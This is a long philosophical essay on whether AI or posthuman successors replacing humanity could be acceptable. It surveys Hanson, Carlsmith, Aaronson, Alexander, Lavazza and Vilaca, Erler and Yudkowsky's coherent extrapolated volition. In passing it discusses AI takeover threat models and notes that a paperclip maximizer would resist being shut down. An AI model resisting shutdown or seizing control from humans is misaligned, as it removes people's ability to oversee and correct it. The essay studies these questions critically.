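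Hanson's definition of descent counts culture as genes, so a machine is our descendant to the extent that it has inherited things like laughter, love and liberty. A paperclip maximizer would have inherited almost none of these, even if humans had built it. We therefore have to know what a machine values before we can say how far it descends from us, so descent can't be a reason to overlook its values. Hanson says that AI systems could inherit some of our key choices, such as democracy over autocracy, but Mowshowitz replies that we don't know how to make them do so.

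Scott Aaronson makes the more basic objection that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can tell him which loyalties he ought to have. Natural selection would favour a man who secretly fathered a thousand children, but this is hardly a reason to admire him. Hanson also makes the milder claim that when it is hard to know what you want, a theory predicting that you want something may give you some reason to endorse it. That might settle a close decision, but Grace's isn't close, because she fears that her descendants could gain vast resources and become of no value to her.

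### Would an ancient Greek reject us?

Whether strange values count against future humans as much as against machines depends on how much human values have changed. Grace suspects that instrumental values have changed a lot, while core values, such as caring about happiness, have stayed much the same. Hanson replies that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us.

Some of his other work supports Grace more than he might like. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* includes an abstract in which he notes that decision theory treats a person's values as fixed, whereas people often use the word for things that change more easily, such as the causes of their faction or the symbols they coordinate around. A society can replace all its symbols without changing its terminal values. *Staying Like Foragers* describes modern values as mainly a reversion to those of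 foragers. But people who revert when they get rich must have kept something all along, perhaps a taste for the forager's life that their ancestors were too poor to indulge. If so, values have moved back and forth within a range, which is poor evidence that they can change without limit.

As a test, Mowshowitz imagines bringing an average ancient Greek or Egyptian to the present. He thinks they would see a great deal of good in it once the shock had passed. They would approve of the long lives and nice houses, and on reflection would endorse most of our values too, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson lists what might offend them. We no longer worship their gods or respect their family lineages. We talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, put romance before devotion to family, and destroy nature on a scale that would bother many of them.

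Mowshowitz replies that many of the old attitudes served a purpose. Greeks worshipped Apollo partly in exchange for practical benefits, and a Greek who learned there was no practical reason to worship him would be willing to stop. Hanson doubts that this covers enough cases, because most people don't regard their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as means to an end.

The result depends on which Greek we ask. A man who owned a silver mine might need a great deal of reflection to approve of abolishing slavery, while the slaves who worked in it would need very little. The choice of people also matters in Hanson's 2026 post *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, where Hanson asks readers to imagine a large group of elites from 1700 who have today's technology, wealth and economic options and have learned new facts. They might come to live much as we do. But elites had the most to lose from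 some of the changes since 1700, so not everyone would share their verdict.

The result also depends on what we count as reflection. Aaronson discusses Rebecca Goldstein's *Plato at the Googleplex*, a philosophy book with invented dialogues in which Plato visits the modern world. As Aaronson describes the book, her Plato accepts modern values instantly. Aaronson finds this implausible, but suggests that after a decade here Plato would find it all ordinary. But people can get used to almost anything in ten years, including things they would be right to hate. We would learn more by asking whether Plato changed his mind for reasons he would have recognised as good before he came. A Greek who thought women incapable of mathematics could meet some who were better at it than he was, and his own standards would require him to give up the belief. It is less clear what we could show him to make him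 respect his ancestors less. He might well endorse some of our values and reject others, however long he thought about them.

Hanson adds that arguments have been a fairly weak cause of changes in values. He may be right, but this doesn't show that the Greeks would reject us on reflection, because people can endorse a change that arguments didn't cause. A society might abandon slavery because machines had made it unprofitable, and a slave-owner who thought clearly might still agree that abolition was right.

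Mowshowitz also applies the test to past cultures. He wouldn't be thrilled if a civilisation filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, but he would be mostly fine with it, and he thinks the same of most past human cultures. Hanson asks whether we should then expect most random futures to be good as well. Mowshowitz says no, because he thinks the results were tolerable due to how biological humans work. In any case, the evidence covers a few thousand years of one species whose brains have hardly changed, so we can infer little from it about humans who edit their genes for a million years, or about uploads, which Hanson thinks could become strange without any obvious limit. Hanson's second premise is more plausible for such descendants than for people with brains like ours.

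### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

Hanson's enthusiasm for strange descendants seems to conflict with his warnings about changes in our own culture. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) worries that rapid changes in our norms are "not mostly driven by reason". He had earlier used much the same observation to argue that we should be more relaxed about machines. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said in a talk that year that he was scared and that there would be "hell to pay". In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he will stay loyal to his loved ones but can't stay loyal to his culture.

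His worry comes from an analogy with biology. He thinks competition between species matters more to evolution than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. One person can easily try out a new song, but a new norm that everyone nearby has to share is much harder to test. Such norms, when bad, disappear mainly when whole cultures fail. A few centuries ago there were many cultures, and famine and war destroyed the weak ones. Now there are far fewer, they rarely fail, and their norms change quickly from within. He therefore thinks our norms are probably drifting away from those that keep a society going. He blames this drift for falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and then halt innovation. He estimates that the progress still to come amounts to only a bit more than half a century's worth at earlier rates.

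*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* combines the two positions. Manufacturers could make digital minds faster than the economy grew, so unless regulation prevented it, wages would soon fall to subsistence level. Poverty, disease and war could then weed out failing cultures as they did in the past. One reader asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent all three, especially disease. Hanson isn't sure that digital minds would solve cultural drift, but says that if they might, this is a reason to prefer them. He also says we should accept changes in their values roughly as large as the changes human values would have undergone without them, even if the changes happen sooner.

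His two positions are therefore consistent. He doesn't much mind if change makes a civilisation unlike us, but he objects if it makes the civilisation die out. The Trajectory's interview with him is titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, which sums up this standard.

But Hanson's standard limits how far he can defend descendants' freedom to choose. He asks Grace why we shouldn't let them choose what they become, as we did. Yet a gentle people who chose to have few children and slowly fade away would fail his standard. He too is judging the future by something he cares about. A civilisation of unfeeling machines that reproduced reliably would pass his test, although he expects laughter and love to last because they are useful. If digital minds do have feelings, his remedy for drift could require enormous numbers of them to live in misery.

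### Being glad of our own values

Hanson tells Mowshowitz that we exist because our ancestors didn't know how strange the future would be and didn't coordinate to prevent it. One might conclude that we should leave our descendants alone, since we are glad our ancestors left us alone.

Joe Carlsmith replies that our gladness proves nothing, because nearly everyone is glad that whatever process created them didn't produce someone with other values instead. If we carelessly created a civilisation devoted to causing as much suffering as possible, its members would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more Greek.

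Perhaps the ancient Greeks would accept our values after full reflection. If Aristotle would have agreed that slavery is wrong once we explained why, then he would have made a mistake by his own lights in preventing abolition. The change since then would be one that earlier people could endorse, which is no reason for us to accept change that we couldn't endorse. Or perhaps the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, as Hanson seems to think. Then they failed, by their own standards, to prevent something dreadful, and it is odd to recommend that we follow their example.

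Carlsmith then grants Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument. Suppose human values, left alone, will drift until our descendants create a world as worthless to us as one full of paperclips. Anyone who wants the future to have value then has a reason to guide human change as well as machine change. Parity requires only that we treat equally worthless futures alike, and we can do that by trying to avoid them all.

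In Quillette, Hanson says that people who want only "aligned" AI want it eternally enslaved or mind-controlled. Carlsmith thinks this confuses changing a person with affecting who will exist. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that present methods of training AI are less innocent, since they don't create a mind from scratch. He also says that we can guide the future without fixing today's opinions forever, by leaving room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection.

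Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. Hanson's best reply is that limiting change everywhere would require some form of world government, which he says would have "enormous perils". He fears that it would keep civilisation in the solar system for ever, where it would slowly decay. He also doesn't think it would help much to wait until we understood more. If the computer designers of 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, he says, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

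This is a serious argument against strict control, but it doesn't depend on parity, since it would be just as strong if only machines were likely to drift. It also leaves room for lighter kinds of guidance. Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are worried mainly about catastrophes in which a civilisation could get stuck for ever, and he points out that Hanson's world government would be another such trap. He compares these traps to rocks in front of a canoe, which we can steer around without having decided where to land.

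### From future humans to oneself

We could respond to Hanson by rejecting future humans along with machines, on the grounds that even slightly wrong values will ruin the future if a powerful enough agent pursues them. Carlsmith shows that it is hard to limit this argument to our successors, because people alive today also differ from one another in their values.

Most of us agree about everyday cases, such as that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track before heading to opposite sides of the map. One kind of utilitarianism, followed all the way, would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and one kind of religious morality would lead to everyone spending their time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Someone devoted to either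 ideal would think the other future wasted the universe.

People who agree about almost everything can still want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. By the strict standard, each faction would be a kind of paperclip maximizer to the others. Selfish people's goals differ more simply, because each person wants good things for themselves.

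If I can't trust anyone else with the future, I am the only safe ruler. But my values may change slightly when I read a book, fall in love or have indigestion, so I shouldn't trust my later self either. Carlsmith follows the argument to the conclusion that "this precise person-moment" must become dictator at once, though that moment will have passed before I finish the reasoning.

He argues that the assumptions behind the fear of machines tend to lead toward this view, so anyone who wants to stop short of it has to reject or qualify one of them. He isn't recommending the view or attributing it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

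The strict view also undermines its own standard. It rules out other people because they would disagree with the values I would hold on reflection. But the person who has finished reflecting is a later version of me, whose values will differ at least slightly from my current ones. If I reject him for that, I can no longer use his judgement to reject anyone else. If I accept him because he changed for good reasons, then a difference in values isn't always disqualifying, and another person's values might differ from mine for equally good reasons.

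### Convergence on reflection

One reply is that people who disagree now would agree, or nearly agree, if they knew more and thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this claim a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If it is true, other humans are safe even by a strict standard. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough to reach such agreement.

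To test the hypothesis, we would have people with different terminal values consider the same facts and arguments for a long time, with no pressure to agree, and see whether their views moved closer together. They would need to agree about extreme cases, such as how to use a galaxy, because most people already agree about ordinary ones. The utilitarians are a discouraging example, since their differences come partly from thinking moral questions through. Aaronson more hopefully observes that people still find the questions in Plato's dialogues relevant after two and a half thousand years, though people can share those questions without agreeing on the answers.

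Even if humans do converge on the same values, whether machines would too may depend on why humans do. If people converge because some moral reasons are better than others, a sufficiently thoughtful machine might reach the same values, but it might not if people converge because they have similar brains. Aaronson's view that parts of morality, such as the golden rule, seem as hard to vary as arithmetic fits the first explanation. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects machines to end up with different values, because contact with reality corrects false beliefs about the world but not strange goals. Hanson uses the term "conditional convergence" for convergence that depends on similar brains. He suggests that minds in one region of the space of possible minds may converge while those in another merely drift, and he notes that the first AI systems will start out roughly where we are.

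Convergence could support either side of the parity dispute. To justify accepting human descendants while rejecting machines, one would need evidence that humans converge and that machines trained on human writing don't.

### Desires that are easily satisfied

Another possible answer is that many human desires may *saturate*, meaning that beyond some point a person has little use for more. Suppose a woman cares most about her family and only then about the rest of the world. If she controlled a galaxy, she could give her family everything they could want with perhaps a millionth of it. She would then use the rest according to her weaker but more generous concerns. So even fairly selfish rulers might create similar and rather good futures.

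The idea depends on which desires remain. If the woman's next concern is that everyone should flourish in their own way, most of us would be content. If it is one particular version of perfect pleasure, she will fill the galaxy with that, and her modest family life will have made little difference. Some selfish desires, such as the wish for high status, may not saturate at all, because only a few people can be near the top however rich everyone becomes.

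The most useful evidence would show how people's aims change as they acquire more than they can personally use. The very rich are the obvious people to study, but their aims may not be typical, because people with unusually ambitious desires are more likely to become very rich. The same selection could happen on a larger scale. If most agents are satisfied with a few planets each, those who always want more may end up with the rest.

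Carlsmith also asks whether, if saturation helps with humans, we could make an AI system's values saturate too. The idea isn't specific to biological minds, so anyone who relies on it to trust other people has to show that machines would be harder to satisfy, or at least that developers wouldn't know how to build machines whose values saturate.

### No single ruler

The test in the strict argument is what would happen if one agent took over everything and shaped it all to a single goal. Carlsmith thinks we should be wary of judging either people or AI systems this way. Humans have never had identical values. They have lived together partly because checks and balances and other constraints meant they didn't have to find out what their neighbours would do with total power.

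Hanson takes a similar view in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that if a powerful AI were merely neutral about some of our values, we couldn't expect the world to conform to those values in the long run. Hanson answers that people already live at peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs, through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These require foreigners to be predictable and to speak languages we can translate, but not to share our values. Different tastes can even help, because rich neighbours who prefer mountains won't outbid you for a house with a sea view. He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances based on shared interests include both.

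A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be too, since other people's values aren't quite ours. Yet he doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though his share of power would be ten times greater. He also doubted that he would be worse off in a world of 80 billion agents of roughly human ability, nine-tenths of them AI systems, unless those systems were warlike, poorly integrated into our culture or naturally inclined to unite against humans.

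Those exceptions indicate what we would need to know. Power would have to remain widely spread, conflicts would have to have humans and machines on both sides, and institutions would have to protect people with little left to trade. Hanson mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses couldn't earn enough to pay for their keep. He thinks humans could avoid this fate with modest savings and secure property rights. But savings help only while those with power respect property, and Carlsmith thinks it would be unsurprising if beings with nearly all the power and no concern for us treated us badly.

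Aaronson raises the same doubt with a historical case. Hanson says that if you were moving to a foreign country, you would ask about its legal system, not whether its people shared your values. Aaronson replies that a Jewish person thinking of returning to Europe in the 1930s might have found a particular country's laws acceptable, but would certainly have wanted to look at its culture too, because law and culture shape each other.

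Another possibility is to build machines that don't want to rule. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) accepts that superintelligent AI might well cause our extinction, but proposes designing it to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such a machine might be safe to live beside even if its values were quite alien. Before relying on this, we would need evidence that developers can give a machine these traits and that the traits would last as it grew more powerful and helped design other machines.

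Even a lasting peace might not produce a future worth having. Carlsmith imagines a complex society of agents that fight and trade with one another, and may have excellent contract law, but want only staples, thumbtacks or other office supplies. A balance of power could protect good things from a dictator, but only if some of the agents with power cared about those things.

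## Drawing the line by what the successors are like

A society of machines that trade staples and thumbtacks under excellent contract law is missing something, and anyone who proposes a feature test has to say what it is. We can ask whether the proposed feature is necessary, meaning that any successor without it would be unacceptable, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that any successor with it would be acceptable. We also need to know whether we could check for the feature before handing over anything we couldn't take back.

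In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander hopes that any successors will be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. Other writers want successors to have greater powers than ours, or to resemble us more closely.

### Consciousness

Alexander says that if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, it would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss". But consciousness isn't enough to make successors acceptable, because beings in constant agony are conscious, and a galaxy full of them would be worse than an empty one. Some people nevertheless treat it as sufficient. The Trajectory's podcast interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which, taken literally, would mean stepping aside even for beings in constant agony.

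It is harder to say whether successors must be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suppose that climate change or an incurable virus is slowly making human survival impossible. They hold that human life has great value, perhaps the greatest in the universe, and that we should try to save at least some of it. They would prefer conscious successors but doubt that anyone could build them in time. So they propose humanoid robots that learn to imitate people, probably without feeling anything.

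Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would preserve part of what we value. The robots could behave morally even without moral motives, and they could go on acquiring knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the robots themselves would have a new kind of value, between instrumental value and the intrinsic value of a sentient being.

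Glannon wrote a commentary on the proposal, and the two philosophers replied in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*. In another commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that robots without experience would be worth much, but first makes the best case for them. Many philosophers think that knowledge, virtue, relationships and satisfied desires are good for us apart from how they feel. If so, perhaps an unconscious machine could have these goods too. And if a person is a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, and these don't require experience, you might even survive human extinction as such a machine.

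Erler asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or become a superb pianist without being aware of it. You might finish your novel, but neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. Erler expects few people to want this. In Erler's second case, systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, run the world and take science, morals and culture ever further without any conscious being noticing.

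The sleepwalker case shows less about successors than it seems. You might refuse the extra years because you would get nothing out of them, but still think it good that the novel existed. The AlphaZero world is a better test because nobody's self-interest is involved. It is hard to see what would be lost if all those machines stopped.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, concede that a perfect "zombie" AI, which carried out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They reply that robotic successors could still work to preserve our heritage and create new forms of life capable of consciousness. They also suggest hybrid successors that would combine digital devices with brain organoids, which are small lab-grown models of the brain.

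This makes the robots very useful if they succeed in bringing back conscious life, but if they fail, they will go on tending a world much like Erler's second case. Building them could be sensible insurance against extinction, but the reply gives us little reason to welcome them as permanent successors.

### Testing for consciousness

Lavazza and Vilaça describe ACT, Schneider and Turner's test for consciousness in machines. Examiners ask the machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and whether it would rather certain kinds of events were in its future or its past. They also see how it handles ideas such as reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies, and can look for behaviour such as commemorating the dead.

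Lavazza and Vilaça point out that advanced language models could easily pass the test unless their training prevented it. A model trained on thousands of human stories about leaving one's body can discuss the subject fluently whether or not it has experiences. Examiners could withhold such stories until after the test, but human writing is full of talk about inner life, and it would be difficult to remove it all and still have a machine that could answer.

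They also suggest giving robots a fixed lifespan and seeing whether they accept it or try to postpone the end. But a machine with almost any goal can further that goal by running longer, so a paperclip maximizer would try to postpone its end too.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its present course, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, we would learn more about whether a machine is conscious by examining how it works than by talking to it.

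Other scholars disagree about what to look for inside the machine. Some who doubt AI consciousness, including Seth, appeal to *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually builds and maintains itself. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees no reason why consciousness should require this. He also argues that engineers could design standard AI systems to have it, and describes a minimal example. So for him, whether a machine has autopoiesis would not settle whether it is conscious. Consciousness has the best claim of any feature to be necessary in an acceptable successor, but nobody has a test for it that both Seth and Schwitzgebel would accept.

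### Separate individuals

Alexander thinks modern AI is on track to produce many individuals, since millions of instances of systems like GPT already exist. But the number of instances may not be the number of beings. Suppose a million copies of a mind start each morning exactly alike, spend the day on different jobs, and merge their memories at night. They may disagree about many things by evening, but they are all alike again the next morning. Engineers could know exactly which memories the copies share and still not know whether to count one being or a million.

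We might want our successors to be separate individuals because friendship, love and rivalry need at least two people, and because a society in which people can disagree has some chance of noticing its mistakes. A single mind that filled a galaxy would have none of this. Yet if it were happy and endlessly curious, it would be harsh to call its existence worthless, so separate individuals are probably not necessary for a future to have value. They certainly aren't sufficient, since a million paperclip makers could also be separate individuals, each with its own workshop and preferences.

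### Art, curiosity and philosophy

Works of art are much easier to detect than experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça mention Ai-Da, a robot painter with human features that looks at objects through a camera in its eye, draws them with a robotic hand, and also produces original works. Few people would accept Ai-Da as humanity's successor just because it paints. Alexander hopes for successors who care about art, and making art is only indirect evidence of caring about it.

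Music is better evidence of what successors are like than a physics laboratory, because it is useless for most purposes. But a machine that learned from human culture might compose only because its makers rewarded it for composing. The evidence would be stronger if machines kept composing for one another after the last human listener had gone, and gave up resources they could have used for their other goals. We could observe that only in a small trial or after handing over the world.

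It also isn't obvious that every successor needs these interests. Many good human lives contain little art and no philosophy, and we don't think less of the people who live them. The requirement is more plausible for a civilisation as a whole. A civilisation in which nobody was curious about anything would have lost something important, even if each member lived no worse than some contented people do now.

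### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, wants successors with capability and intelligence well beyond ours. According to The Trajectory's *Brian Thomas Swimme*, his interview series Worthy Successor explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He doesn't welcome every possible replacement, since his interview with Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2026) covers "succession scenarios to avoid".

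Greater capability isn't enough to make a successor acceptable, as the paperclip maximizer shows, and it doesn't seem necessary either. Most parents would leave the world to children no cleverer than themselves, provided the children could look after it. Capability is easy to check, and developers already measure it constantly, so there is a danger that people will judge a successor's worth by capability alone because it is the only part they can measure.

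Faggella's word for what matters most is *potentia*. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, thinks it means something like "the spark of life", though he admits he isn't sure. A more sympathetic reader might take it to mean life growing more complex in a way that respects the individuals who take part. We could reach opposite verdicts depending on which reading we use. A machine that absorbed every living person into one enormous intellect might be a great success under the first reading, but it would plainly fail the second because it would not have respected the individuals. Until we know which reading is right, we can't use potentia to judge possible successors.

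Critics also ask how such a standard would apply to ordinary life. In an essay about artificial girlfriends, Faggella recommends virtual "muses" that make a man focus and work harder by drawing on his wish to earn a woman's love. Most people in love would think this reverses the means and the end. If a standard seems to miss the point of love, we should be cautious about using it to choose humanity's successors.

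### Handing on human traits

Lavazza and Vilaça want their robots to resemble us much more closely. All would presumably be rational, averse to harming others, and inclined to appreciate everything humans appreciate. Some would succeed particular people, whose memories they would store as stories, images, sounds and smells. The model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. In the novel, a mother who fears that her sick daughter will die wants Klara to learn the girl's ways well enough to take her place.

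Wanting successors who appreciate what we appreciate could mean wanting them to judge things as we do or to enjoy them as we do. A robot that feels nothing could rank soups exactly as a good cook does. If ranking is enough, the trait is easy to copy and to check, but it's less clear why we should want to pass it on. If appreciating soup means enjoying it, the requirement is again that successors be conscious.

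Choosing whom to copy raises a similar difficulty. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that nobody could build billions of sophisticated robots, so somebody would have to choose. Since they value sentient beings most, they suggest favouring people with the richest inner lives, who might be writers, artists, or people who have lived long or suffered a great deal. But the replicas would probably have no inner life. If so, a copy of a poet chosen for the depth of her feelings might write in her style but would not have those feelings.

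Copying only good people isn't enough either. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would make the best society, because people sometimes need to be tough with one another to live together well. A trait can therefore be admirable in some members of a society but harmful if everybody has it. We would need to judge mixtures of traits as well as individual traits, and there are far more possible mixtures than anyone could examine.

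They propose giving this task to a machine-learning algorithm, a "super-expert" that might avoid the biases of human experts and settle a question too complicated for majority votes. They suggest that people could vote to rely on it, and that its trainers might start from general characteristics such as non-violence and concern for others. But by choosing those characteristics, the trainers would already have made the most important decision. The algorithm might calculate how many assertive robots a peaceful society needs, but it couldn't determine that peace was worth having unless somebody had specified what counts as success.

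### What happens when we ask for as much as possible

Even a sensible criterion can lead to bad outcomes if somebody tries to maximise it. Some people in the technology industry say complexity is what ultimately matters, since brains, societies and most of the things we love are complex. One standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. Random noise scores highest, because a program has to list every detail to describe it. Maximising entropy, a measure of disorder, would instead lead to a universe of evenly spread gas, and minimising it would lead to a universe at absolute zero where nothing moves.

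Intelligence perhaps seems safer only because nobody has an agreed formula for it. Critics suspect that any formula would have an equally silly maximum. Happiness has a similar problem. We would need to define it so well that a powerful machine could increase happiness as defined, at the expense of everything else, without our losing anything we cared about. We also can't rely on people's choices to judge whether the machine has got it right. Someone forced to take enough fentanyl may go on choosing it, but that doesn't give other people a reason to take it.

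Critics of successionism make the same point with a story about a forest. You are enjoying a walk when a stranger offers to replace the trees with something even more forest-like. You say you prefer real plants, and he asks what you like about them. You mention that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects in them. He promises plastic plants and drones that do more of each, and accuses you of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

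People who find succession less absurd reply that a plastic forest is obviously worse, and that the stranger hasn't tried hard to imagine a better one. A better forest might have living trees the size of redwoods, with worms and slugs in the soil that collects on branches 200 feet up. It might also have peaches, walnuts, fireflies and glowing mushrooms, but no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. The forest you were defending may be poor by comparison. Loggers have cut down about 96% of the old redwood forests on America's west coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the east.

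This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing could be better than what we have. It also shows that the stranger was wrong to treat a few remarks about forests as a complete definition and then stop asking whether anyone liked the result. The designer of the peach and walnut forest keeps what people love about forests and removes things they dislike. She also doesn't need to replace every forest on Earth, because people also value variety.

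The objection is strongest against people who want as much of some feature as possible. If we rank beings by how much of a feature they have, anything with more of it ranks above us. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel considers whether a being with much more of whatever gives us moral standing might deserve priority over us, as a human deserves priority over a frog. But a test of acceptability can set a minimum instead, as a driving test does.

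Some people might also choose a successor without using a formula or trying to maximise anything. For example, a woman who has known an AI for thirty years and finds it wise, poetic and compassionate might rather leave the future to it than have children. She might be wrong about whether it feels anything, but the story of the plastic forest gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Two successors, five tests

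Most of these tests rule out the paperclip maximizer, so trying them on successors that people disagree about reveals more. The Bathers are a billion conscious minds who each enjoy the same perfect afternoon in a warm sea, over and over, while automatic machinery keeps them safe. The Makers are a billion machines that write symphonies, argue about infinity and are scrupulously kind to one another, but feel nothing. Each group lacks roughly one of the things missing from the minds Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined.

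The Bathers have real defenders. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* reports that some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, think highly of futures with wireheading (stimulating pleasure directly) or hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible).

| Test | The Bathers | The Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Pass | Fail |
| Separate individuals | Doubtful, since all their experiences are alike | Pass, if individuals need not feel anything |
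| Art, curiosity and philosophy | Fail | Pass, if making and investigating are enough |
| More capability than humans | Fail | Pass |
| Rationality, aversion to harm, appreciation of what we appreciate | Mostly fail | Pass, if behaviour is enough |

The Makers pass the most tests by a wide margin. But Erler would say the Makers' world has little value, and the Bathers' defenders would prefer the perfect afternoon. Counting passes has the same weakness as averaging the components of value, since nearly all of the Makers' passes depend on whether we require experience as well as behaviour.

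It also matters whether the same beings have all the features. Suppose the Bathers and the Makers shared a galaxy. Their civilisation would contain joy, symphonies and philosophy, so it might satisfy every item on Alexander's list. But the Makers would feel nothing when they wrote the symphonies, and the Bathers, who do feel joy, would never hear them. Sharing a galaxy would hardly improve either population. Most of us want somebody to enjoy the music, and a list applied only to a civilisation as a whole can't guarantee that.

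The table omits how the Bathers or the Makers came to power. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Two civilisations could match on every feature on his list even if one inherited the Earth peacefully and the other killed everybody to get it.

### Does a list stop the slope?

In the series of generations that drift towards paperclips, stage 501 fails any reasonable list of required traits, because it has no friends, art or curiosity for its own sake. A list helps much less in the middle of the series. If any friendship or music at all is sufficient, then stage 500 passes, because its members still have two or three days a year for such things. That line is exact but in a ridiculous place. If successors need *enough* friendship and music, the line moves to a more sensible place, but then we have to say how much is enough,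 and "enough" is vague just as "acceptable" was.

A longer list can move the vagueness but doesn't remove it. Suppose everyone agrees that successors have enough friendship up to stage 40 and too little from stage 120, and enough art up to stage 20 and too little from stage 160. If a successor needs both, the doubtful cases run from about stage 20 to stage 120. If either is enough, they run from about stage 40 to stage 160. People who agree about friendship and art could still disagree about stage 140 because they combine the two differently.

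Consciousness might supply an exact line if it ends at a definite point. But every generation before the last could be conscious, so the test might rule out only stage 501. If consciousness fades gradually, it adds another vague boundary, which nobody knows how to locate.

So a list rules out the last stages of the slope but doesn't settle where in the middle to draw the line. It does make the argument about the middle more useful, because someone who rejects stage 300 no longer has to say that its people are too strange. She can point out that they have two or three weeks a year for their families, their friends and everything else they love, and ask her opponent whether that is enough.

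## Drawing the line by how the change comes about

Two people who can't agree on which traits successors need may still agree on a fair way to decide. Yudkowsky (2004) looks for one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a machine that will shape the whole future. They are good people by their own standards, and they fear ruining everything through a mistake they can't see. So they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that he would accept and that might still lead him out of his deepest errors. They should then follow that advice themselves, since their own errors may be just as deep.

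If each side wrote a list of required traits, the lists would contradict each other. But both sides might accept a process test, which is a rule about how the future may change. For example, the rule might be that people must be free to argue about a change, or that nobody may impose one by force.

### What we would want if we knew more

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has *decided* on box A but his *volition* is for box B, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everyone alive. Yudkowsky proposed it as the first goal for a very powerful AI, but it can also be used to judge successors. A change is acceptable by this test if we would approve of it after our wishes had been corrected in the same kind of way.

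The correction starts by working out what each of us would want if we knew more, as with Fred and the boxes, and if we thought faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. The correction also covers what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. Finally, the correction includes what we would want if we had "grown up farther together". People develop by living and arguing with others, and a prediction of what each of us would become alone in a padded cell would miss that.

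The procedure then combines everyone's corrected wishes. Where it can't predict what people would decide, it leaves their options open. Where wishes conflict, it gives more weight to those held strongly and consistently, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. It counts only the desires that people would want counted. It can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that, which is why Yudkowsky calls it an initial dynamic. It is meant to find out what solution we want, which might be quite different from the procedure itself.

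If humanity turns out to have no coherent wishes even after all this correction, Yudkowsky says the machine must shut down rather than guess.

He also measures how far a corrected wish is from the present person. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish once somebody explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance wish would be completely incomprehensible to you. Most disputed successors are presumably at a medium or long distance from us.

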